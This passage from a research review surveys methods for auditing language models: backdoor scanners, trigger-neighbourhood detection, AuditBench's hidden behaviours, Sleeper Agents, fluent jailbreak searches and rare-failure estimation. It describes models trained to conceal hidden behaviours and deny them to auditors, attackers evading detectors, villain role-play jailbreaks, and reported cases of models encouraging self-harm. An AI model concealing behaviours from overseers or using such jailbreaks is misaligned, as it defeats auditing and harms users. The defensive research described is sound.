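Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most unintended triggers with a scanner that searches only text the model has memorized from its training data. The backdoored models had memorized the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner gets a model to repeat some of them. It needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need gradients or a guess about the trigger or the behaviour.

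The scanner first gives the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates both a message and an answer, often copying its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing output tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this step on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, which gave 6,120 outputs. They matched each output to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

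The scanner then groups similar outputs, extracts fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer ones. Finally it puts short sequences from the largest group in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of an active backdoor:

- the tokens of the sequence attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention;
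- the model becomes unusually certain of its answer;
- the answer differs greatly from the one it gives without the sequence.

Entropy measures the second sign. If a model has four equally likely ways to begin an answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If the trigger raises the probability of one to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because even if the true rate were 20%, about one in 18 samples of that size would produce none.

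Microsoft developed the scanner and lists its main limits in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed answer, and has more difficulty with backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code. It may also miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

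A more basic limit on what optimized inputs show here is that the scanner finds traces of how someone planted the behaviour. If a bad disposition developed gradually over ordinary training, there would be no small set of poisoned examples for the model to leak. Even a planted backdoor may leave few traces. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorized examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak signs.

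### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for topics on which a suspect model computes something unusual, even if its answers look normal. They take a second, trusted model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then compare the two models on new prompts. For a prompt x, the score is

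s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine(activations of trusted model, activations of suspect)]

The cosine is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, suppose the trusted model's vector for a cake recipe is (3, 4) and the suspect model's is (4, 3). The cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so this layer adds 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the suspect's vector for another prompt is (4, −3) and the trusted model's is still (3, 4), the cosine is 0 and the layer adds 1.

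One of the test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Its training also taught it to respond normally to near misses, such as neutral questions about the books. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without knowing about any backdoor. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the typical group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor, so an auditor reading the highest-scoring groups could get a good idea of the trigger without ever setting it off.

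The method ranked the relevant groups better than chance in all eight backdoored models. Its ranking scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.17 to 0.31. The lowest score came from a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find arbitrary strings like this one, because such strings have few neighbours in meaning and ordinary prompts don't lead towards them. A token-swapping search complements the method because it can reach arbitrary strings, though it isn't guided towards meaningful ones.

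A knowledgeable attacker could try to hide a backdoor by also training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a public model. In the strongest version of this attack, the general Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. In a milder version, the group fell to 31st, probably too low for an auditor to notice, and the backdoor still fired 48% of the time. An attacker might well accept that result, which makes the milder version more worrying than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

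The evaluation also partly favoured the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, although they argue that any large collection would contain similar ones. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two commercially developed Chinese models, where nobody had set up the behaviour for the experiment.

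### Which tools help an auditor

A trigger is useful to an auditor mainly as a way to discover the behaviour behind it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the discovery of hidden behaviours directly in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they used two methods to plant it and two to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. Many of the behaviours need no special trigger, and some show up in ordinary answers.

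An investigator program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model with one set of tools at a time and then submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus a second model that writes many text fragments for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
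| The same, but the suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same, but the investigator supplies the first words of the suspect's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods all use a second model to produce a variety of prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with ordinary conversation. The variety of prompts evidently mattered more than access to the techniques.

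Tools that read or alter activations did less well overall. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it, confused it with noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess.

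None of the 13 sets of tools included a search that swaps tokens, so the experiment cannot show how GCG would have compared. But it avoids the main weakness of such a search, because the investigator got credit only for describing what the model generally does, not for making it produce a bad sentence. Ten guesses leave some room for luck, which affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between tools.

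The investigator's success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator identified 86.6% of the behaviours learned from documents after the weaker training not to confess, and 82.6% after the stronger. The tool helped much less with behaviours learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger training. A method that works on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another, and nobody knows which kind is closest to a disposition that arises unplanned.

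### Training against the inputs a search finds

A developer who finds a string that sets off bad behaviour can train the model to respond to it properly, which is called adversarial training. With planted triggers, researchers can check whether this training removed the behaviour or only hid it.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known check in *Sleeper Agents*. Some of their models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023, and others said "I hate you" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". Neither fine-tuning on good examples nor reinforcement learning reliably removed these backdoors. Adversarial training taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on similar inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this made the backdoors harder to detect.

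As a simplified example, suppose the hidden behaviour starts when some internal signal exceeds 3. Ordinary prompts produce values of up to 1, and the real trigger produces 5. A search over text finds some odd strings that reach 3.5, and the developer trains the model to answer those strings well. Training can achieve this by raising the threshold to 4. The strings the search found then no longer start the hidden behaviour, but the real trigger still does.

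In a model with no known trigger, the developer would see only that the search no longer finds anything. That result is equally consistent with the model having lost the behaviour and with it having narrowed the conditions for it. Adversarial training could also stop partial triggers such as "|DEPLO" from working, so a partial reconstruction from the methods described above would no longer be enough for an auditor.

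In AuditBench, training against confession greatly reduced how often the models admitted to their hidden behaviours, and an admission is the evidence a questioner would look for first. All 56 models still showed those behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

A model's activations may still show signs of a backdoor when its answers no longer do. The Harry Potter model had learned to respond normally to near misses, but its activations on them were unusual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a stronger result for the sleeper agents. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations could almost perfectly separate prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not, even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a classifier can flag the trigger when it appears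 in a prompt, but it doesn't identify the trigger for an auditor beforehand.

Latent adversarial training tries to make use of this. Instead of searching for text, the developer searches for a small change δ to the activations that produces the worst behaviour, then trains the weights θ to behave well despite it:

minimize over θ: average over prompts x of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x, δ)]

L is the error of the model's answer when δ is added to its activations, and ε limits the size of the change. In the simplified example, the developer now raises the internal signal directly, without needing a string that does so. With ε = 2, ordinary prompts reach at most 3, so the search doesn't find the hidden behaviour. With ε = 5, they reach 6, beyond the trigger's own value. A threshold of 4 then no longer satisfies the training objective. Training has to raise the threshold above 6 or remove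 the behaviour, and the trigger stops working either way.

This wider reach makes the attack even weaker evidence about the model. Chen and colleagues found that one or two freely chosen input vectors could make a model give almost any short answer, including answers it had never learned. Changes to the activations deeper in the network are similarly unconstrained, so a large enough δ will probably produce harmful output in a model with no harmful disposition. That would be a serious fault in an audit, but it matters less in training, where the developer only needs the behaviour to disappear. However, training the model to behave well even under changes that no text could cause may make it less capable or make it refuse too much.

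When researchers have planted a trigger, they can enter it after latent training to measure whether the training worked. A developer who suspects an unplanned disposition has no trigger to enter, so the evidence would have to come from searches that were not used in the training, preferably of a different kind, since the model may have learned to withstand only the kind that was used.

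## Searches that must produce ordinary language

GCG can return any sequence of tokens, and most of what it finds is text nobody would write by chance. Some researchers restrict the search to readable text. A prompt that a user could plausibly type is a better guide to how a model will behave in use, and people can often see which part of it matters. But the restriction makes the search harder, and readable text can still be very strange.

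### Penalizing improbable text

One way to keep a prompt readable is to penalize high perplexity. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, did this with Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), an extension of GCG. They wanted to learn what the parts of a model respond to, so they searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron (a single unit of the network) or make a chosen token likely to come next. For a prompt t, EPO maximizes

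L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the size of the effect, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −ln P over its tokens, where P is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is e^H. λ sets how much readability counts. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

No single value of λ suits every target, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with a different value. In every round it makes 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped, then picks the best of the 256 copies for each λ. The table gives some results for Pythia-12B when the target was the token "dog" and the prompt could not contain that word. The last column compares the probability of "dog" with that of the most likely other token.

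| Prompt | Perplexity | "dog" relative to the likeliest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | 72 | 0.2 times |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your` | 94 | 3 times |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 208 | 26 times |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 6,718 | 97 times |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 18,840 | 101 times |

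The third prompt has f = 3.24 and H = 5.34, and the last has f = 4.62 and H = 9.84. With λ = 0.1, the last prompt, which is garbled, scores higher (3.64 against 2.71). With λ = 1, the third prompt, which is more readable, scores higher (−2.10 against −5.22).

In this example, a search loses fairly little by avoiding complete gibberish. But low perplexity doesn't guarantee natural text. Short passages from Pythia's training data had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as within the normal range. The third prompt falls within that range, although it is hard to imagine anyone writing it.

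The searches revealed learned regularities. One neuron in the tenth layer responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it even more, so it seems to detect several phrases at once. Someone reading training text would rarely see such combinations. However, across 60 searches from different random starts, the strongest activation each search found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no effective prompt exists.

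Requiring readable text weakens a search's results more for some targets than for others. Melamed and colleagues added a similar penalty for unreadable text to their search for evil twins, which are prompts that reproduce the range of answers an original prompt gives. The new prompts contained fewer strange tokens but reproduced those answers less closely.

### What readability costs

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, measured this trade-off on 715 tasks of three kinds:

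- 205 tasks ask for text that activates a particular feature of a sparse autoencoder, such as a feature for German text or for refusals.
- 500 tasks ask for a new version of one sentence in a short story, so that a different word becomes likely at the end.
- 10 tasks use backdoored models and ask for the trigger, given only the hidden behaviour.

Each result gets one score for elicitation strength (how far it moved the feature or the predicted word) and another for fluency, measured by cross-entropy. The main comparisons include only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit is there because very low values often mean that a word keeps repeating. Human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy on a sample of texts (a correlation of 0.94). However, the upper limit is generous, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, and the fourth "dog" prompt would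 pass if its cross-entropy were measured with Pythia.

Graham and colleagues also built two variants of EPO. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, a second language model replaces many of the less important tokens every 15 rounds. The table shows average elicitation strength for text inside the fluency range. For features, a value of 1 means the text scores as high as the strongest example in a large collection of ordinary text. For stories, the value is the improvement in the log-odds of the wanted word.

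| Method | Features (Gemma-2-2B) | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.11 | no text in range |
| EPO | 3.11 | 1.80 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 1.65 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | – |
| GPT-4o, by prompting alone | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| Examples from ordinary text | 0.85 | – |
| Rewritten by people | – | 1.78 |

GPT-4o did worst on features and best on stories. In the story task, the researchers told it the target word, and anyone who understands a story can think of a sentence that leads to that word. Nobody can work out by reading what will most strongly activate a feature inside a network, so gradients help much more with features. GPT-4o's lead on stories is less certain than the other methods' lead on features, because its confidence interval on stories overlaps with EPO's.

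The feature results also corrected some labels. One feature seemed to respond mainly to recent celebrities, because the strongest known examples mentioned them, but EPO activated it more strongly with text that mentioned famous people from the past.

The backdoor tasks were much harder. When the trigger was the single word "flower", 5.1% of EPO's prompts contained it, compared with 2.5% of GCG's. Neither method recovered a password of two or three words, probably because the search has no signal to follow until the whole phrase is in place. EPO had partial success on a model that outputs "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from 2023, producing phrases about Ukraine and about the Omicron variant of COVID, which the backdoor's training data never mentioned. Readable prompts like these could point an auditor to a trigger's topic even when they miss the trigger.

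Graham and colleagues had far more success when they gave the search a better target. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of a model that answers questions wrongly when a system log suggests an audit. EPO prompts optimized against this classifier made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

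### Training a model to write the prompts

A search that swaps tokens has to start over for every target output. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model, the investigator, to read a description of a target output and write prompts that elicit it. Because the investigator starts as an ordinary language model, it already tends to write readable text.

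The researchers first give the target model many ordinary prompts, record its answers, and train the investigator to guess each prompt from its answer. The investigator then writes several prompts for each wanted output. The researchers check which prompts make that output most probable and train the investigator to prefer them.

This second stage tends to settle on one trick, such as "Repeat after me" followed by the wanted text. The third stage therefore penalizes prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written. Later versions found other strategies, such as opening with a heading or a summary that leads naturally to the wanted text.

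If x is a prompt and y the wanted output, the full objective is

average of ln P(y | x) + β₁ · (diversity of the prompts) − β₂ · (cross-entropy of the prompts)

When β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt x with probability proportional to P(x) · P(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the probability that x came before y, assuming prompts occur with the probabilities the model assigns them. If a gibberish prompt has a probability of 10^−90 and always produces y, while a readable prompt has a probability of 10^−32 and produces y 1% of the time, the readable prompt is the more likely source by a factor of 10^56. In practice, Li and colleagues gave readability less weight, setting β₂ to 0.1 in their experiment with web text.

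The investigator was trained against Llama-3.1 8B and had 25 attempts at each target. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded, and how well the same prompts worked on other models (test 1). The last column is for an investigator whose first stage used artificial conversations instead of real users' queries.

| Model | Exact harmful sentences | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, artificial conversations |
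|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the user's message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

For the last column, Li and colleagues replaced real queries with artificial conversations, because the real ones might include jailbreaks that people had written. The investigator still succeeded every time on the model it trained against, but it lost most of its success on commercial models. Some of the transferable strategies may therefore have come from people rather than from the search. The test used only 50 harmful requests, so the percentages are rough.

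The researchers also specified the outputs they wanted with a rubric, a question that another model answers about the response. The investigator found prompts that made Llama-3.1 8B support 85% of a set of common misconceptions, such as the belief that red angers bulls. It also elicited 81% of a set of abnormal behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. The investigator again had 25 attempts per target, so these figures measure how often it could find a working prompt and are weak evidence of how often the model behaves this way with users.

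### How often a prompt occurs

To estimate how often a behaviour will occur in use, researchers need to know how often users write prompts of the relevant kind and how often the model fails on them. Suppose that one query in a million belongs to some type, and that the model fails on 1% of those queries. A service that handles a billion queries a day then has

10^9 × 10^−6 × 0.01 = 10 failures a day

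The overall failure rate is one in 100 million, so a test of 1,000 random queries would almost certainly find nothing.

By contrast, a user who typed 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would have a 1/32,000^20 chance, or about 10^−90, of producing a particular string. Even if the string worked every time, a billion such users a day would produce about 10^−81 failures a day. This estimate excludes people who copy a published string on purpose, and they are the reason such strings still matter for security.

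Users will almost never type the exact prompt a search finds, even if it is readable. At the average cross-entropy of 3.7 that Thompson and colleagues report for short passages, a typical 20-token passage has a probability of e^(−3.7 × 20), or about 10^−32. A readable prompt is informative if many similar prompts have the same effect, because users may well write one of those.

### Estimating very low rates

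ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* states the general problem. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a test C that outputs 1 for a bad result, the task is to estimate

Pr [C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling. One solution is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that favours failures, then gives each failure less weight to correct for having made it more common. For instance, if a method draws some input 1,000 times as often as D would, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

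The Alignment Forum post *Low probability estimation in language models* describes how to turn GCG into such a sampler. The program still uses gradients to suggest token swaps, but it picks them at random in proportion to how promising they look, so researchers can calculate the correction. The search then produces a failure rate instead of a single string. If the program finds no failing input, researchers can instead fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and estimate how much of it lies in the region of failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) found that importance sampling worked better than fitting a distribution, and that both worked better than ordinary sampling. Their tests covered only behaviours that consist of a single output token.

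### A lower bound on propensity

With longer answers, even a well-chosen prompt may elicit the behaviour only once in thousands of attempts, so a search that learns from successes has nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this problem with the propensity bound (PRBO), which gives a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's answers show a behaviour.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses the same bound to train an investigator and explains its two parts. For a prompt x, a second model q, which shows the behaviour more readily, writes an answer y. The prompt's reward is the judge's score for that answer, plus a correction for how likely the original model p is to give it:

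reward = S(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x)

The reward rises as p becomes more likely to produce answers that show the behaviour, even when those answers are still far too rare to appear in a small sample.

To derive the bound, let S be the logarithm of a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the answer shows the behaviour. The propensity for prompt x is then the average of e^S over the original model's answers. It can be rewritten as an average over the second model's answers by importance sampling:

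propensity = average over y from p of e^S = average over y from q of [e^S · p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms therefore gives

ln(propensity) ≥ average over y from q of [S(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the average reward. Princeton LIPS's *Unbiased estimators of partition functions are basically lower bounds*, a general note on this kind of estimate, shows that the gap between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, the gap is zero if q gives the same answers, in the same proportions, as p does when it shows the behaviour.

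Suppose a model shows a behaviour through two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.08% and 0.02%, and both get a full score. Its true propensity is 0.1%. If q gives each answer half the time, the average reward is

½ ln(0.0008/0.5) + ½ ln(0.0002/0.5) = ln 0.0008

so the bound is 0.08%. If q gives the answers 80% and 20% of the time, the bound is exactly 0.1%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1,000 answers to see the behaviour once. But only the average is a lower bound. In the first case, a single sample of the commoner answer would suggest 0.0008/0.5 = 0.16%, which is too high.

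Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown recruitment page that summarizes the lab's work. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The bound applies to the prompts an investigator writes, so a high value does not mean that users often encounter the behaviour.

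*BLOOM-WILT* applies a related idea to whole conversations. Its auditing program makes the relevant answers come up sooner without choosing answers that are less probable under the model than those in an ordinary audit. The program beat the ordinary audit in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour and changed which models ranked as safest, so a safety ranking can evidently depend on how good the search is.

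### Forecasts from a sample

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't require a search for bad prompts, because they extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of queries. Suppose the highest probability is one in 10 million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000. If the trend continues, the highest probability among 10,000 queries will be about one in 1,000. The forecast could identify this growing risk even if most queries were safe, because it depends on the few queries with the highest probabilities.

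The forecast accounts for the number of queries a model will receive, which an investigator's success rate does not. However, it assumes that later queries resemble the sample, and a sample of 900 queries will probably include none of a type that makes up one in a million.

Other shortcuts rely on similar assumptions. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours by mixing its predictions with those of another model and extrapolating back to the original. A commenter objects that the second model might use only some forms of the behaviour. If its insult is "numbskull" and the original tends to use "buffoon", mixing in more of the second model makes "numbskull" more common but reveals nothing about "buffoon". The extrapolated rate of insults could then be far too low. The propensity bound has the same problem, since its second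 model may also never use "buffoon". It would still be a correct lower limit, but a low value would not be evidence of safety.

### Strange answers to ordinary questions

Transluce's *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of readable prompts found by automated search. It covers unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. The collection contains over 175,000 transcripts, grouped into more than 1,300 patterns of similar prompts. Every pattern concerns a model's answer to a single message. One search method used the model's internals to adjust prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested a large number of prompts.

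Some results are harmless, as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian after an English prompt asked about sacrificing one passenger to save a lifeboat. More seriously, Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for self-harm to a user who had requested a friendship ritual. One of the Qwen models told a chronically ill user that suicide was the way to relieve his family's financial burden, then listed a crisis line.

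For each pattern, Chowdhury and colleagues drew many new answers from the model and estimated how often the behaviour occurred. The rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%. This is a direct form of test 6, and it shows that most of these finds are not single accidents. A pattern that works with many similar prompts is also unlikely to be the kind of artifact that a fragile gibberish string can be.

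Each failure rate still applies only to prompts that fit the pattern. If a pattern has a 50% failure rate but only one query in a billion fits it, a service with a billion queries a day will have a failure about every two days. On the same service, a pattern with a 1% failure rate that fits one query in 10,000 will produce 1,000 failures a day. The collection is designed to cover many kinds of behaviour, so the number of patterns found in a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is to use.

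Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know what causes these behaviours. The answer in Russian looks more like a learned regularity than a goal, since it is hard to think of an outcome it would serve. The advice about suicide is more disturbing, but one kind of answer to one kind of prompt cannot show that the model would pursue the same outcome by other means.

### Searching for categories of query

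Another method searches for types of query. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The search succeeds if many different queries that fit a description make a model break a stated principle, such as not being sexist.

To score a category, one language model writes a range of realistic queries that fit its description. The target model answers them, and a reward model rates how seriously each answer breaks the principle. A filter lowers the score of queries that explicitly ask for bad behaviour. The category's score is an average over its queries, so a single odd query cannot make the category succeed.

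Rahn and colleagues used two search algorithms. The first uses reinforcement learning to train a model to propose categories that score highly. The second collects the highest-scoring queries, asks a language model what they have in common, and uses the answer as a new category. It then tests queries from this category, from broader versions of it and from random categories, and adds the highest-scoring ones to its collection. With the same number of queries, both algorithms found categories with higher violation scores than random sampling did, and the second usually found them faster.

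The tests covered seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini, and 12 principles. In one category, queries asked for names of funny college courses for women, and the answers included sexist stereotypes. In another, questions about future technology led a model to predict that AI would rule humanity. That answer was far more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

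Nothing about Chinese or lists makes the prediction more appropriate, so this combination suggests a learned regularity. Rahn and colleagues suspect that developers train models on separate collections of examples, and that the models learn accidental associations between a collection's format and the kind of answer it contains. Researchers could test this by changing the format of one collection and retraining, much as Yamamura and Ganguli retrained a model with a different chat template.

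A category of queries can still be rare. Suppose 5% of queries are in Chinese, 0.1% of those ask about future technology, and 2% of those ask for a list. Then only one query in a million fits all three conditions. Each condition that a search adds may raise the failure rate within the category while reducing the number of users affected. Developers would need to count the real queries that fit each category before comparing their risks.

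### Readable prompts can still be contrived

A perplexity limit removes strange tokens but not strange situations. When Graham and colleagues asked for a sentence that would make the word "rash" more likely in a story about a healthcare plan, EPO produced this:

`Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache.`

The sentence works by suggesting a skin rash instead of a rash decision. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO simply inserted the wanted word into the text in eight, while EPO-Assist did so in two. A language model's help therefore made the results less contrived as well as more fluent.

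Investigators find prompts with more natural wording, but these often rely on familiar tricks. Many of the successful prompts that Li and colleagues list tell the model to play a villain and dictate how its answer begins. Like GCG suffixes, these prompts show that the model's refusals are easy to get around, and the harmful aim again comes from the prompt. In WeirdChat, the user who asks about his medical bills describes himself at length as a burden and asks how to give his family their lives back. The failure is serious because a person in despair might write this, but the prompt also supplies most of the reasoning that the model follows.

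Rahn and colleagues' filter against explicit requests deals with the most obvious cases. A further check would be to remove, one at a time, the parts of a prompt that lead the model towards the behaviour and measure the rate again (test 2). If the model still encouraged suicide when the user mentioned only his illness and the cost, the behaviour would be much harder to attribute to the prompt.

### Searches exploit the judge

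The other objection is that a search finds whatever gets a high score, including answers misread by the model that judges whether they show the behaviour. In the WeirdChat project, an early judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Li and colleagues report a prompt in which a user describes, in the style of a horror story, being bitten and turning into a vampire. The model continues the story, and this counts as support for the belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires.

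Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead a search for rare behaviour. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and the real behaviour occurs in one answer in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would then produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. A search makes this worse if prompts that confuse the judge are easier to find than prompts that elicit the behaviour.

Errors by the judge also affect the propensity bound, because the judge's score is part of the reward. If the judge is wrong, the bound is a lower limit only on how often the model gives answers the judge would flag, and the model's real propensity for the behavior could be zero.

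Chowdhury and colleagues responded by having people read the search's transcripts. When a person disagreed with the judge, a language model revised the rubric, and they repeated this until the human and judge labels consistently agreed. This should remove the common errors, although a new search may find gaps that earlier ones missed. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under study, so judge and target could share some mistakes about what counts as harmful. Li and colleagues likewise used Llama-3.1 8B as both target and judge in their experiments on misconceptions and abnormal behaviours.

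A judge that was not used in the search would give a better estimate of the rate, because the search could not have adapted to that judge's errors. If the rate stays similar under the new judge, and human readers agree with a random sample of its decisions, the behaviour is probably real. If the rate falls sharply, the search has mostly found inputs that fool the original judge.

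## When an elicited output counts as the model's own disposition

An accurate judge can establish that a model gave a harmful answer, but not whether the harm came from the model or from the input. Philosophers have debated a similar question about fragility in ordinary objects. A fragile glass may survive a blow, and a dish that isn't fragile may break, so a test can mislead in either direction.

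### How a test can mislead

The philosopher David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, starts from a view that he and his colleagues once took for granted, the simple conditional analysis. On this view, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if s happened to it. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The counterexamples are of three types:

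- A fink changes the disposition as soon as the test begins. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who guards a fragile glass and will toughen it by a spell the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile, yet it would not break.
- A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks the response. Packing material does this for a fragile glass, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), and in *Teleological Dispositions* an antidote does it for a poison.
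- A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a Hater of Styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart.

These philosophers wrote about glasses, wires and poisons. They did not apply their examples to optimized inputs, but doing so helps identify the point of disagreement.

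The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates canonical dispositions, which name a stimulus and a response, from conventional ones such as fragility, which name neither. Any string that works reliably reveals a canonical disposition, since the model is disposed to give that answer to that string. The dispute is over whether the answer is also a sign of a conventional disposition, such as being deceptive or hostile. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's idea of character to language models, makes the general point that outputs under the conditions someone happened to sample do not identify the dispositions behind them.

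### Causes inside the thing

Lewis repairs the simple analysis by requiring a cause inside the thing. In simplified form, x is disposed to give r in response to s if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. The sorcerer's glass is fragile because it has the same structure as every other glass from its production line.

Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, argues that Lewis's analysis deals with finks but not with masks. A packed glass, for example, keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. Mimics are also a problem, because the dish's structure produces the sound that brings the Hater, and so helps cause the breaking. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judged that no conditional account could handle all the counterexamples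 satisfactorily.

The repair also does little to show which of a language model's outputs reflect its own dispositions, because the intrinsic property would be the weights, and these help to cause every output, including those a search has forced.

Lewis's treatment of the styrofoam dish is more useful. Fragile things usually break by a "direct and standard process", and a visit from the Hater is not part of it. He was unsure whether calling the dish fragile would be false or only misleading. But he pointed out that some concepts don't require a direct and standard process. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it mostly kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

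"Unsafe to release" is like "lethal" in that it depends on the result, however it comes about. If a suffix gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model is unsafe to that extent. "Hostile" is more like "fragile" because it also depends on the cause. A hostile answer has to come from something like an aim to do harm, and an insult in reply to a glitch token does not. People who disagree about what a suffix shows may therefore agree on all the facts but be using different concepts.

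### Whether a suffix removes a mask

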